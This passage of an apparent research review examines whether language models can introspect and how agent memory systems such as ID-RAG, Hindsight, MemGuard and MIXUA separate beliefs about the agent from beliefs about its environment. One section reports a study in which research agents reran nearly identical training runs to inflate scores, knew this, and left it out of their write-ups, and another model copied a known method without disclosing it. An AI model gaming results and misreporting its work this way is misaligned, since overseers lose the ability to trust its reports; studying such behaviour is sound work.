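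Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such reports are about the model's internal state. In Lindsey's design, "someone changed my activations" and "something is odd" are true in the same trials. They therefore added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but its activations were unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these as injected thoughts. When the models could also choose "manipulated text", Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

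Zou and colleagues have a partial answer. When they wrote the concept's name at one of the ten positions without planting anything, models seldom named that position, so an odd word in the text isn't enough. But one odd word is a much weaker influence than an instruction to be obsessed. The two groups also disagree about what counts as introspection. Zou and colleagues accept detecting an anomaly if the report depends on an internal change in the right way. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own state as such, because a simple rule that printed a warning whenever some activation grew too large could pass the same test.

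For an agent that keeps notes, the confusion of sources matters more than the definition. A model that mistakes pressure from the prompt for an injected thought could also mistake an idea from a web page for its own. A model can also make the opposite mistake and form a false belief about its environment from its own internal state. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) planted concepts in a vision-language model, which processes pictures as well as text. In 49 per cent of trials with one wording of the prompt, the model listed the planted concept among the things it had seen. It correctly reported the concept as a thought in under 3 per cent.

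A model's denial is also weak evidence that nothing happened. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compared versions of Gemma 3 27B. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, the model reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. The finished assistant raised no false alarms but detected only 10.8 per cent of injections at a fairly low injection strength. Suppressing its tendency to refuse requests raised detection to 63.8 per cent and false alarms to 7.3 per cent. Training a model to deny having thoughts may therefore keep it from reporting some of what it can detect.

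### Success at a task

A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives an 80 per cent chance happen about 80 per cent of the time. Language models can learn to predict whether they will answer a factual question correctly. Binder and colleagues cite one comparison with outside models. It used systems about as capable as GPT-3, and its results were mixed but generally positive.

Agents on longer tasks have done much worse, as in Kaddour and colleagues' finding of 77 per cent predicted success against 22 per cent achieved. The cost of such overconfidence is easy to calculate if the agent is assumed to give the same forecast for every task. A standard measure of error, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0:

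0.22 × (1 − 0.77)² + 0.78 × (0 − 0.77)² ≈ 0.47

Lower scores are better. Answering "50 per cent" every time would score 0.25, and answering "22 per cent", the agent's actual success rate, would score 0.17. The agent could reach 0.17 without introspection by counting successes in its log. To score lower, it would have to distinguish the tasks it will complete from those it won't and vary its forecasts accordingly.

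An agent can misreport its finished work, even though this should be easier to get right than a prediction. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each of computing time on specialised chips to invent a way of training models. Their methods were compared with one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Both write-ups implied success, but Sol's method, adjusted for its slowness, achieved 15 per cent of the published method's gain, and Fable's didn't improve performance at all.

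When their methods made little progress, the agents repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the random differences between them. If an agent runs a useless method ten times and the scores follow a bell curve, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level. In its transcript, Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Fable mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out.

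The transcripts show that both agents had recognised in their reasoning that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores, but they left this out of their write-ups, so lack of self-knowledge doesn't explain the misleading reports. Owen and Bye can't tell how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, had probably encountered the human method in training. It searched the code for the method's name and based its solution on a partial version of the method, but didn't mention the method in its write-up.

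This was a single research task with a handful of models, so it can't show how often agents overstate their results. The log is still a better source than the write-up, because a reviewer can count the training runs in it and find the search for the method's name. An agent that stored only its own summary would later read that its method works, and could build on a result that came from chance.

A log is less useful for judging whether the work is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents spent six days on the research questions of two unpublished papers and completed all the engineering. The papers' human authors rejected both results, and one recurring fault was that the agents misjudged what is good enough to publish. An agent can therefore report accurately that every experiment ran and still be wrong that the project succeeded.

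### Why narrow access doesn't produce a good self-description

These abilities are compatible with the weak self-predictions that Blandfort and Pawar measured, because the two kinds of test require different information. A planted concept is present in the activations while the model answers, but the rate at which the model abandons correct chemistry answers is a pattern across many conversations. The model may have no internal state that records that rate.

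Simulating a reply doesn't close this gap. A model may be able to predict the first word it would write, but an agent's trajectory also depends on how websites and users respond, which is outside the model. An agent could correctly predict its first click on the expense form but not how often it completes such forms. This fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that training a model to predict features of single replies barely improved its reports about general tendencies.

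The habits that Betley and colleagues trained were also unusually simple, since the model always took the riskier option. Ordinary habits vary with the situation. Blandfort and Pawar scored models on whether they could tell in which situations a habit was stronger. A model can correctly report that it has a habit without being able to predict when the habit will appear, as the models that couldn't name their own triggers also suggest.

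After the failed click, the agent might write "I wasn't sure which part of the page was the button". If it writes this straight away, the note may reflect a state that affected where it clicked, though nobody has tested such reports in agents. Anyone can check "I submitted the claim" against the list of submitted claims, so that report needs no introspection. "I am bad at forms" is about many attempts, so the agent needs its log to check it.

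## Designs that keep self and world in separate stores

Most memory systems keep a note about the agent, such as "I am bad at forms", in the same store and format as a note about its environment, such as "the submit button is broken", even though the first can be checked against the agent's log. The alternative is to keep different kinds of statement in separate stores, with rules for what an agent or program may write to and read from each. Concordia does this only partly, using separate questions for the agent's situation and its character but answering both from one memory.

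Other designs divide the memory itself. They divide it in different ways, and none splits it exactly between information about the agent and information about its environment. Most also change several other things at once, so it is hard to tell whether the separation caused a better score.

### An identity the agent cannot rewrite

In Smallville, a character's traits are entries in the same memory stream as everything that happens to it, and recent trivia can crowd them out as the stream grows. To prevent this, Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues (2025), in *ID-RAG*, gave the traits a store of their own. The store is a knowledge graph, a collection of short statements that each link two things, such as "Alice is politically conservative". Before every action, the system goes through these steps:

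1. The program combines the latest observation with the most relevant entries from the ordinary memory stream.
2. A model reads the result and picks the kinds of identity statement that matter now, such as values or profession.
3. The program finds those statements in the graph, writes them out as sentences and adds them to the prompt.
4. The model chooses an action.

The full design also includes a step that updates the graph from experience and a check that blocks out-of-character actions. Platnick and colleagues left both for future work.

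They tested the rest in a Concordia simulation of a mayoral election in Riverbend, an invented town, with two candidates, two voters and an agent that spread disinformation about one of the candidates. Each run lasted seven steps of one simulated hour each. Alice is a conservative planner who wants to preserve old buildings, and Bob is a progressive planner who wants to replace them with new technology. Only these two candidates had identity graphs, with about 15 links each, and the researchers scored only them.

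The experiment compared three versions of the candidates. In the baseline, the model wrote a new self-description from the memory stream at each step. In another version, the prompt contained the candidate's whole graph, and in the ID-RAG version it contained only the statements the program had retrieved. Each version ran four times on each of three models.

At every step, the researchers measured identity recall by asking each candidate 20 questions, such as "What is your profession?" A program scored how close each answer was in meaning to the correct one, with 1 as a perfect match. Baseline scores centred on 0.56 for GPT-4o, 0.53 for GPT-4o mini and 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B. ID-RAG produced the clearest gains with GPT-4o mini, raising the scores at the seventh step from 0.51 to 0.58 for Alice and from 0.52 to 0.60 for Bob.

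The ID-RAG candidates could query the graph during the quiz, and the correct answers came from that same graph. A higher score therefore shows that the right text reached the prompt, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the candidate's view of itself had resisted any pressure to change.

The candidates' actions are better evidence. GPT-4.1 rated from 1 to 10 how well each action fitted the candidate's identity, and Alice's actions scored higher with ID-RAG on both GPT models. Bob's reported improvement is weaker evidence because it came from the version with the whole graph and appeared only after the first few steps. Qwen's candidates scored around 9 in every version because they kept repeating the same conversations, so a character can score highly without being coherent.

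The researchers also measured "convergence time", the real time a simulation took to get through its seven steps.

| Version | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 127 minutes | 524 minutes |
| ID-RAG | 19% shorter | 58% shorter |
| Whole graph in the prompt | 41% shorter | 22% shorter |

Platnick and colleagues attribute the slow runs to agents that got stuck in loops until the simulation's referee stopped them. The times also depend on how fast the model provider responded, and each is an average of only four runs. GPT-4o was fastest with the whole graph in its prompt, so its benefit came from having a clear self-description. Retrieving only parts of the graph made its runs slower. GPT-4o mini was faster with the shorter selection, possibly because it could not handle the full text well.

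The experiment can't show that separation protects an identity from false reflections. The researchers wrote both graphs by hand, and nothing in the simulation, including reflection, could change them. The graphs also describe a role, made up of values and a career, and nothing that happened in Riverbend could have shown that Bob was wrong to prefer new technology. By contrast, an agent has to learn a belief like "I often misclick" from experience and drop it once an engineer repairs the click tool.

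A frozen graph also doesn't keep self-descriptions out of the memory stream. An expense agent with this design could still write "I am bad at forms" there, and the program could retrieve the note in the first step and place it beside the statements from the graph. Even in the tested versions, the candidates' feelings about their recent progress came from the memory stream.

### Evidence in one place, opinions in another

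*ID-RAG* protects a self-description by fixing it in advance. Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight is 20/20*, let the agent's beliefs change but try to keep them apart from the evidence. Their system, Hindsight, has four stores, which they call networks:

- The world network holds facts about the surroundings, such as where a user works.
- The experience network holds what the agent did, in the first person, such as "I recommended Yosemite National Park to Alice for hiking".
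- The opinion network holds judgements, each with a date and a confidence score from 0 to 1.
- The observation network holds short summaries of a person or thing, which a model compiles from the stored facts.

After a conversation, a model extracts two to five facts and assigns each one to a network. The program links entries that mention the same person or thing, are close in time or meaning, or describe a cause and its effect. To answer a question, it runs four searches in parallel (by meaning, keyword, link and date), merges the rankings and adds the top entries to the prompt, up to a size limit. After the model answers, the program uses another prompt to extract any opinions from the answer and stores them.

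Suppose the expense agent clicks the submit button and the page doesn't change. "I clicked submit and the page did not change" belongs in the experience network, and "I think the submit button is broken" belongs in the opinion network, perhaps with a confidence of 0.6. If the program retrieves both a week later, the agent can see that its opinion is based on a single attempt. It couldn't tell this from the note "The submit button on this site does not work" alone.

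Hindsight also revises opinions. When a new fact arrives, a model decides whether it supports, weakens or contradicts each related opinion, or has no bearing on it. The program then changes the confidence *c* by a fixed step α, keeping it between 0 and 1:

- supporting fact: *c* + α
- weakening fact: *c* − α
- contradicting fact: *c* − 2α

In Latimer and colleagues' example, confidence in the opinion that Python is the best language for data science goes from 0.70 to 0.85 and then to 0.55, which fits a step of 0.15. With the same step, two more failed clicks would raise the expense agent's confidence from 0.6 to 0.9. If the agent had clicked the same wrong point each time, those clicks would be no evidence, as in the earlier calculation. The formula treats repeated observations as independent, so the model that labels the facts would have to detect the repetition. If the agent later found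 its claim in the list of submitted claims, that should be nearly conclusive, but the rule would only return the confidence to 0.6. The model may also reword an opinion when it meets contradicting evidence.

All of this depends on how the model first sorts the note. If it files "the submit button is broken" as a world fact, the note gets no confidence score. This is a real risk, since Kwon found that two memory products turned uncertain remarks into flat statements. A judgement can easily pass for a fact even in Hindsight's own prompt for writing entity summaries, which tells the model to leave out opinions and assumptions but gives "John is detail-oriented and methodical in his approach" as an example of a good factual summary.

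It is also unclear whether "I am bad at forms" belongs in the experience network, which holds biographical information about the agent, or the opinion network, which holds its judgements. In the opinion network, the note would sit beside the agent's opinions about the website. The four networks therefore separate evidence from inference much more clearly than they separate the agent from its environment. A search can also return entries from all four, so opinions about the agent and opinions about the website can appear in the same prompt.

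Each agent also has a short first-person background description, which a model updates when a user supplies new details. New details generally replace old ones that conflict with them. In one example, a single message changes the agent's birthplace from Colorado to Texas. A user's remark that the agent is hopeless at filling in forms could enter the background in the same way, without being checked against the experience network.

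### What Hindsight's scores measure

LongMemEval is a set of 500 questions about long conversation histories. In the version Latimer and colleagues used, each history has about 115,000 tokens across roughly 50 sessions. GPT-OSS-20b, a fairly small open model, answered 39.0 per cent of the questions correctly with the whole history in its prompt and 83.6 per cent with Hindsight. Its accuracy rose most on questions that combine information from several sessions, from 21.1 to 79.7 per cent. With larger models, Hindsight reached 91.4 per cent.

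The comparison uses the same model on both sides, but Hindsight differs from the baseline in more than its separate networks. It also differs in its fact extraction, links, four searches, reranking of results and much shorter prompts. Latimer and colleagues don't report a version that puts all the entries in one network and keeps everything else the same, so the separation might have contributed most of the 44.6-point gain or none of it.

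The questions also make little use of the opinion network. Because the benchmark tests recall of facts, the researchers set the agent's disposition to neutral and discouraged strong opinions. The questions closest to self-knowledge are about what the assistant said earlier in a single session, and accuracy on these rose from 80.4 to 94.6 per cent. None of the benchmark's categories covers the agent's abilities or habits.

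An independent evaluation from July 2026 suggests that such gains may not carry over to other material. In *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko (2026) loaded 81 research papers into several memory systems and asked 66 questions about them. The simplest system cut the papers into chunks of about 1,000 characters and retrieved those closest in meaning to the question. With a target of about 30,000 characters of retrieved text, it scored 7.25 out of 10 and Hindsight scored 6.53. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is 0.18 to 1.30.

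The budgets were not equal in practice, because Hindsight's server returned only about 19,000 characters whatever the target. At their default settings, the two systems returned similar amounts of text and scored 7.22 and 6.81, and Hindsight was slightly ahead on the hardest questions. Hindsight is also designed for conversations, but here it received whole papers and rejected the three largest. The evaluators' own competing system, Theoria, did no better than plain retrieval in the same test (7.19).

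This evaluation didn't vary the separate networks either, so it gives no reason to think they are harmful. Its more useful result is that scores depend strongly on the amount of retrieved text. One system, Graphiti, fell from first place to joint last when the researchers limited the text it could return and stopped it from returning whole papers. Latimer and colleagues' paper has an unfilled placeholder where the retrieval limits for their benchmarks should be, so readers can't check whether the amount of retrieved text affected Hindsight's main results.

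Sheverev and colleagues also describe a case where a memory system's structure was wrongly credited for its performance. MemPalace, which arranges memories in imaginary rooms, became known for finding the right text 96.6 per cent of the time on LongMemEval. Independent analysts found that this score came from an ordinary search over verbatim documents that didn't use the rooms; turning the rooms on lowered the score.

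*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (Roynard, April 2026) objects that Hindsight keeps everything forever. It argues that different kinds of entry need different rules for change. A newer fact should replace an older one but keep a link to it, experiences should fade unless they recur, and lessons about how to behave should change only when enough evidence has built up.

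The objection applies more to the world network than to the opinion network, where confidence does fall. If the button on the expense site is repaired, Hindsight can store the new fact, but it has no rule for marking the old one as replaced, so a search may return both. The entries carry dates, and the prompt for summaries includes an instruction to prefer the most recent or best supported fact, so the agent may be able to work out which is current.

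Roynard's own proposal would treat "I am bad at forms" as provisional if the lesson came from a single episode. The lesson would become stable if it held across three or more independent sessions, and an "anchor" that resists change if it survived ten or more rounds of consolidation without contradiction. This works well for lessons that the agent keeps testing. But an agent that believes it is bad at forms may hand every form to a person, so it never completes one that could contradict the note, and a false self-description could become an anchor without being tested. Roynard built stores for facts and experiences, but no separate store for such lessons.

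### Isolating facts, events and procedures

None of the results for Hindsight isolates the effect of its separate stores. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closer in *MEMGUARD*. They measured accuracy as they added each part of their system in turn. The system, MemGuard, divides memories into stable facts, events and procedures.

Ha and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether to take ibuprofen for a headache. The agent's memory contains a fact (ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma), an event (a friend took ibuprofen and felt better) and a procedure (recommend common painkillers for headaches). All three are about the same topic, so a search by similarity may rank the friend's experience above the warning. They call this "heterogeneous memory contamination". It occurs between types of memory, rather than between beliefs about the self and beliefs about the environment.

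To see how common such interference is, they sampled 300 wrong answers that existing memory systems had given to questions about long conversations. They used fixed rules and GPT-5.2 to trace each error to the earliest step that had failed. Some questions had no answer in the conversation, so the system should have declined to answer them. On these questions, 97.7 per cent of the errors began when the system wrote to memory, for example by storing an unsupported inference as a fact. On answerable questions, 63.8 per cent began at retrieval. Interference between types contributed to 66.6 per cent of the errors on unanswerable questions and 55.6 per cent of those on answerable ones.

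The figure for writing fits the other evidence that false notes enter the store early and persist. The figures for interference are harder to interpret because a shared store returns a mixture of types for almost any question. To show that mixing causes errors, researchers would also need to know how often it accompanies correct answers.

MemGuard writes and reads memories in five steps:

1. A model breaks the conversation into small units and gives each one a single type. It then makes a second pass to find anything it missed.
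2. The program compares each unit only with entries in the store for its type. An event can't overwrite a fact, for example.
3. The model records links between related entries, including entries in different stores.
4. When a question arrives, a model estimates how useful each type will be, and the program divides its search accordingly. With a budget of 20 entries and weights of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, it would retrieve 12 facts, 6 events and 2 procedures.
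5. The program follows the links from those entries to related ones, ranks the results and adds the best to the prompt.

Ha and colleagues tested these parts on PerLTQA, a set of questions about people's personal histories and relationships.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One shared store | 76.3% |
| Separate stores | 69.7% |
| Separate stores, with the search divided by question | 74.2% |
| Separate stores, with a divided search and links | 79.4% |
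| The same, without the second pass for missed information | 77.7% |

Separation alone lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. Ha and colleagues argue that it scattered evidence that belonged together, which is plausible because adding links restored more than 5 points. The complete system beat the shared store by 3.1 points. But the ablation did not include a single shared store with links, so the links could account for the whole gain.

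In Roynard's tests, too, the benefit of separate stores depended on how well the system directed each question to the right one. In a small pilot, a system with one store for facts and another for experiences answered 46.3 per cent of 80 questions correctly, compared with 33.4 per cent for a single flat store. But the system chose between its stores using the benchmark's question labels, which a working agent wouldn't have. In a test on two conversations, with a simple keyword rule choosing instead, the separate stores scored 12.5 points lower than the flat one. An expense agent would face the same problem, because "Why did my claim not go through?" could be a question about the site, the agent or both.

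MemGuard's main gains are in the accuracy of the memories it writes. On HaluMem, a benchmark for hallucinations in memory systems, its extracted memories were 89.5 per cent accurate, compared with 61.9 per cent for the best of the other systems. However, MemGuard ran on GPT-4.1-mini, while the other results came from an earlier paper that used GPT-4o. Ha and colleagues call this comparison conservative because GPT-4o is the stronger model, but when they ran MemGuard on GPT-4o, using a fifth of the data, its accuracy was only 74.5 per cent. That is still a gain of roughly 13 points, about half the gain with GPT-4.1-mini.

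Cleaner memories didn't always lead to better answers. MemGuard answered 59.5 per cent of HaluMem's questions correctly, compared with 67.2 per cent for MemOS, another memory system. On LongMemEval, with GPT-4o-mini, MemGuard scored 60.0 per cent and MemOS 77.8 per cent. MemGuard was much better than a third system, A-Mem, at declining questions that had no answer (89.5 against 68.8 per cent). For an agent that acts on false notes, that ability may matter more than average accuracy. But MemGuard is slow to write memories, taking nearly 18 seconds for every ten entries.

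MemGuard's types do not divide self from environment. "I am bad at forms" and "this site logs users out after ten minutes" would both be stable facts, so they would share a store, and one could affect how the model reads the other. "I clicked submit" and "the server went down" would both be events. The results are still relevant as a warning, because storing self-descriptions apart from environment beliefs would also separate evidence that an agent sometimes needs to combine, such as its misclick rate and the state of a button.

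### Lessons for one agent and lessons for everyone

The design that comes closest to giving an agent's own lessons a separate place began with a different problem. Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Remembers What?*, wanted several users and several agents to learn from one another's work without exposing private information. Their system, MIXUA, gives every lesson a scope, which determines who can read it:

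- Global lessons are for everyone, such as a defect in a software library.
- User lessons follow one user to every agent, such as a preferred document format.
- Agent lessons follow one agent to every user, such as a quirk in how it calls tools or a mistake it tends to make.
- Pair lessons are for one user working with one agent.

This closely resembles the test of imagining a different agent on the same site. "The submit button stays grey until every field is full" is true for any agent, so it should be global, while "I click ten pixels too low" is true of one agent, so it should be an agent lesson. But "this button ignores clicks from my software" would also be an agent lesson, even though it describes the fit between the agent and the site. The agent scope therefore mixes self-descriptions with facts about the environment that matter to only one agent.

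After each round of tasks, a model divides every trajectory into reusable and private material. Two separate writers, usually running on Claude Opus 5, turn the material into lessons, so the agents don't write these lessons about themselves. The writer that sees private material can write only to the user and pair scopes. Each lesson includes the situation it applies to and a record of the tasks, agents and outcomes behind it. A lesson about an agent's mistakes is therefore based on a log with a known result, which is better evidence than the agent's impression of itself.

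Wang and colleagues tested MIXUA with five invented users and seven agents. The agents combined different models with different programs for running them, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. They attempted 171 tasks, mostly in programming, in each of three rounds. In the last round, agents without memory passed 72.0 per cent of the tasks. The gains below are averages for the second and third rounds. "Preferences kept" is the share of users' document preferences, stated only in the first round, that the agents still followed later.

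| Scope removed | Gain over no memory | Preferences kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 points | 90% |
| Global | 9.0 points | 90% |
| User | 10.5 points | 81% |
| Agent | 14.8 points | 91% |
| Pair | 15.2 points | 93% |

Removing the agent scope lowered the score by only half a point, which is well within the variation between runs. The writer could still record the same lessons elsewhere by stating the condition in words, such as "when agent X builds this project". So for ordinary tasks, a label inside a shared store worked about as well as a separate store.

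To find out when the agent scope matters, the researchers designed tasks in which the right way to build a piece of software differed between agents and could be learned only from earlier test results. They also limited the prompt to about one entry per scope, to imitate a crowded store. With the agent scope, agents passed 89 per cent of these tasks and never used another agent's method. Without it, they passed 40 per cent and used another agent's method 14 per cent of the time, because a single global entry often described the wrong agent or gave only general advice.

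With the normal amount of room in the prompt, the pass rates were much closer, at 93 and 85 per cent. The separate store therefore helped in this test mainly by reserving space for the agent's lesson about itself, so that a global lesson about the project could not push it out. The researchers designed the tasks so that agents needed conflicting lessons, and the small effect on the main benchmark suggests that such conflicts are rare in ordinary programming work.

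A similar test supports the pair scope. Users asked one agent to keep certain work details to itself. Those details appeared in the prompts of their other agents in 95 per cent of personal tasks without the pair scope and 22 per cent with it.

Another result raises doubts about how specific the agents' lessons were to each agent. The researchers froze the stores after the third round and tested them on 20 new tasks. In one condition, they gave every user, agent and pair lesson to the wrong owner and left the global lessons unchanged. Compared with an empty store, stores with misassigned lessons raised pass rates by 6.2 to 10.8 points across four versions of MIXUA, and stores with correctly assigned lessons raised them by 5.0 to 9.4 points. With misassigned lessons, however, agents followed far fewer of their users' preferences. Agent lessons alone raised pass rates by at most 3.4 points,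 and none of these gains was statistically significant.

Most of the useful knowledge was evidently about the tasks, which fits the finding that a model's description of itself suits other models almost as well. But the test measured usefulness, and a lesson can be true of one agent without making a difference on 20 particular tasks.

Some of MIXUA's advantage over a single global store may also come from differences in the material its writers received. The global store gained 11.5 points in its basic form and 13.2 when its writer also received the private material, compared with 15.3 for MIXUA. In a test with 100 users and randomly assigned tasks, the global store gained 7.3 points and MIXUA 5.8, a difference that could be due to chance. Separate scopes helped in the test with five users, but the benefit may shrink as the global store fills with useful lessons.

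By default, the program puts an agent's own lessons and the global lessons in the same prompt. The scopes stop one agent's habits from misleading another, but a lesson about an agent's own clumsiness can still affect how that agent interprets a broken button.

### Identity and memory in plain files

The simplest separate stores are text files. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, keeps a description of the agent's character in one file and its long-term notes in another. Both people and the agent can edit either file. Sheverev and colleagues trace the memory files of modern coding agents to MemGPT, which established the idea that an agent should manage its own memory. LangMem, a memory library, lets an agent rewrite the standing instructions in its own prompt.

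With files like these, the division between self and world depends on where the agent chooses to write. After the failed click, it could add "The submit button did not respond on Monday" to its notes, or "I am unreliable with web forms" to its character file. The second choice has wider effects if the program includes the character file in every prompt, as Smallville's did with its cached self-descriptions.

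A memory system may have no category for self-descriptions. According to Roynard, the coding agent Claude Code sorts its memories into four types: user, feedback, project and reference. All four are stored as plain text and follow the same rules for keeping and changing entries. None is specifically for the agent's own abilities, so a note that the agent often misreads error messages would probably go under feedback, beside the user's comments on its work.

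Files also depend on the agent to read them. Wang and colleagues tested a version of MIXUA with one file per scope, which the agents had to open or search themselves. This version raised the pass rate by 14.5 points, compared with 16.3 when a program retrieved the lessons automatically. The agents also needed more turns per task (17.0 against 13.9) and followed fewer of users' preferences on new tasks (75 per cent against 90). Plain files kept most of the improvement in pass rate, but the agents sometimes missed what was in them. Separate writers produced the files, so the test doesn't show what happens when agents edit their own.

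An editable character file can record facts that a frozen identity graph would miss, such as "my clicks land ten pixels too low", but it can also hold claims that are false or out of date. If every change to the file had to cite the trajectories behind it, a person or another model could check the claim, much as MIXUA's record of sources allows.

However, an agent that keeps its beliefs about itself and the world in separate files still uses the same judgement to write both. Gemini 2.5 Pro could have written its overblown response to the AI Village staff's correction into two files as easily as into one.

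## How to test whether separate stores help

People who build separate stores expect different kinds of notes to damage each other when they share one. For an agent's notes about itself and its surroundings, the argument goes like this:

1. In a mixed store, a statement about the agent can overwrite a statement about its environment or take its place in the prompt, and the reverse can also happen.
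2. Separate stores prevent this.
3. Separate stores therefore reduce contamination.

Hindsight, ID-RAG, MemGuard and MIXUA leave the conclusion untested, because none of them divides memory exactly between self and environment.

### Overwriting and crowding out

Memory programs do overwrite some facts. *LEDGER* (2026) asked 93 questions about what was true on earlier dates, after the facts had changed. Mem0, a program that extracts facts from conversations, updates entries in place, so the old values were gone. It answered 27 questions correctly, compared with 74 for a model that had the whole history in its prompt.

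In that test, a newer version of a fact replaced an older one. "I am bad at forms" would overwrite "the submit button is broken" only if the program treated the two as versions of one memory. A model that merges similar entries might do this, for example by combining them into "I can't submit forms on this site", but nobody has counted how often it happens.

The evidence for crowding out is better. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) argues that bulky records of events and tool calls push rarer facts out of shared search results, and recommends separate but linked stores. MIXUA's tests support this, since reserving space for an agent's own lessons helped when the prompt had little room.

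The second premise holds for overwriting if the program compares each new note only with entries in the same store. It holds for crowding out only if the program also reserves room in the prompt for each store.

### Errors before filing and after retrieval

The conclusion still doesn't follow, because contamination can also happen before the program files a note or after it retrieves one.

The same model writes the notes for both stores. If it wrongly concludes after the failed click that the button is broken, it puts a false note in the environment store, even though that is the right store for a note about the button. In *CreaMem*, Sun, Que and colleagues (2026) had two models audit 500 entries in a memory system with separate stores. One model found an unsupported central claim in 6.4 per cent of the entries and the other in 9.6 per cent.

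A false note can mislead an agent whichever store it is in. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, had models answer questions using only a shared store. When the store held a false belief and nothing that contradicted it, the models repeated the belief in 97 to 99 per cent of cases. Separate stores could make this worse if the contradicting record is in a store that the program doesn't search.

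After retrieval, notes from both stores usually go into one prompt, where "I almost never misclick" can still affect how the model interprets an unchanged page. A program could prevent this by leaving the agent's notes about itself out of any question about the site, but the agent needs its misclick rate to judge whether the button works, as the earlier calculation showed.

A test that counted every such influence as contamination would therefore give the best score to an agent that ignored relevant information.

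### What a comparison has to hold fixed

Replacing one memory system with another changes how the notes are divided, but according to *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026), it can also change what the system extracts and writes, how it searches, how many extra model calls it makes, and the order and length of the text in the prompt. A test of whether separate stores help therefore has to use at least the same entries, amount of retrieved text, number of model calls and model in each condition.

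In *MemDelta*, Wang (2026) measured how much such details matter by changing one at a time. On 88 questions from LongMemEval, Mem0 scored 72.7 per cent and a plain search of the original conversations scored 61.4 per cent. Wang then replaced the plain search's embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that a program can compare meanings. The plain search's score rose to 73.9 per cent, so Mem0's apparent 11-point advantage had come from the weak embedding model in the search it was compared with.

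Mem0 also made more than 1,000 model calls to process each history, while the plain search made none. Similarly, a design with a separate writer for each store goes over the evidence twice, which alone could produce better notes.

Changing the answering model can reverse a result. With the whole history in the prompt instead of search results, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 14 points higher and Claude Sonnet 31 points lower. Sonnet often replied that the conversation didn't contain the answer when it did. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) also found that the benefit of a memory system depended on the model, so a test of separate stores should use at least two models.

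Results also depend on how answers are scored and which questions are asked. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) scored the same set of answers at 32 by counting matching words and at 60 when a model judged their meaning. It also compared a memory that weighs evidence by Bayes' rule with one that keeps only the latest value. On three conversations from LoCoMo, a common memory benchmark, the simpler method did no worse, because ordinary conversations rarely contain conflicting evidence. Weighing the evidence scored 100, against 67 for keeping the latest value, on a test built around contradictions and outdated facts, where the memory could also estimate how reliable each statement was. A benchmark without such conflicts can't show whether separate stores protect an agent from them.

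*SPECMEM* (2026) tested a controlled split in a system that speeds up agents by drafting their tool calls from earlier ones. Dividing the store by user while keeping the total size the same gave users privacy but slightly lowered the system's score for accepted drafts, from 20.06 to 19.91. In the shared store, between 14 and 68 per cent of the drafts a user received had come from other users.

### Regrouping the same entries

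CreaMem's ablation, a test that removes or changes parts of a system, is the closest existing design to a fair test of separate stores. The system keeps notes on a user's traits in three stores (daily life, work and interests) and dated events in a fourth. A family hike, for example, produces both an event ("went hiking on May 7") and a trait ("spends weekends on family outdoor activities").

Sun and colleagues used the same extracted entries and changed only how they grouped them. Each version retrieved 20 entries per question, and Gemini 3 answered and graded LoCoMo's 1,540 questions. Without the event store, three trait stores scored 2.3 percentage points higher than a single pool of the same traits. Sun and colleagues also tried one, two, four and five trait stores, but three worked best.

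The gain is small, has no error bars, and seems to depend on the model. With GPT-4o-mini, all the versions that used only traits scored between 40.3 and 41.4 per cent, so dividing the traits can't have added more than about one point.

Correct filing doesn't seem to matter much either. When Sun and colleagues deliberately misfiled 40 per cent of entries, moving them from work to interests, accuracy fell only from 54.6 to 53.4 per cent. CreaMem can search several stores for one question, so it may still have found many of the misfiled entries.

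CreaMem also takes an equal number of candidates from each store, which makes the retrieved entries more varied. Dividing the entries among stores at random might have the same effect. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) included this control in a test of another system. Stores with randomly assigned entries supplied 49 per cent of the evidence needed to answer the questions, compared with 65 per cent for stores grouped by similarity of meaning and 77 per cent for the system's own grouping. What went into each store therefore mattered in that test. The same paper measures the memory budget in characters that reach the model, which is stricter than CreaMem's limit of 20 entries.

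CreaMem's full system scored 75.1 per cent, 9.2 points more than the event store alone, which was the largest reported gain. But the full system also had the traits to draw on, and no version in that comparison put events and traits in one pool, so the gain isn't evidence that separating them helps. The notes are all about the user, who is part of the agent's environment, so the ablation also doesn't test whether beliefs about the self and the environment contaminate each other.

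### Trying to refute beliefs

A rival remedy is to tie each belief to evidence and try to refute it, whatever it is about. *EvoBelief* does this for beliefs about the environment:

1. When an outcome contradicts the model's prediction, or a decision depends on something unknown, the system forms a hypothesis that a certain action, under certain conditions, will have a certain observable result. It can keep rival hypotheses about the same surprise.
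2. It checks each hypothesis against later events or runs an experiment, deciding beforehand which results would support or contradict it. An unclear result counts neither way.
3. A hypothesis normally becomes a rule once it has support from at least two episodes and two different sets of objects. The event that suggested it is never enough.
4. Counterexamples narrow the rule, suspend it or retire it.

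Only established rules can change the agent's predictions and plans. The agent's summaries don't count as evidence, so "I am bad at forms" could not support or refute a rule about the button. Dixit and colleagues similarly replaced the agent's own account with failure signals parsed from the log.

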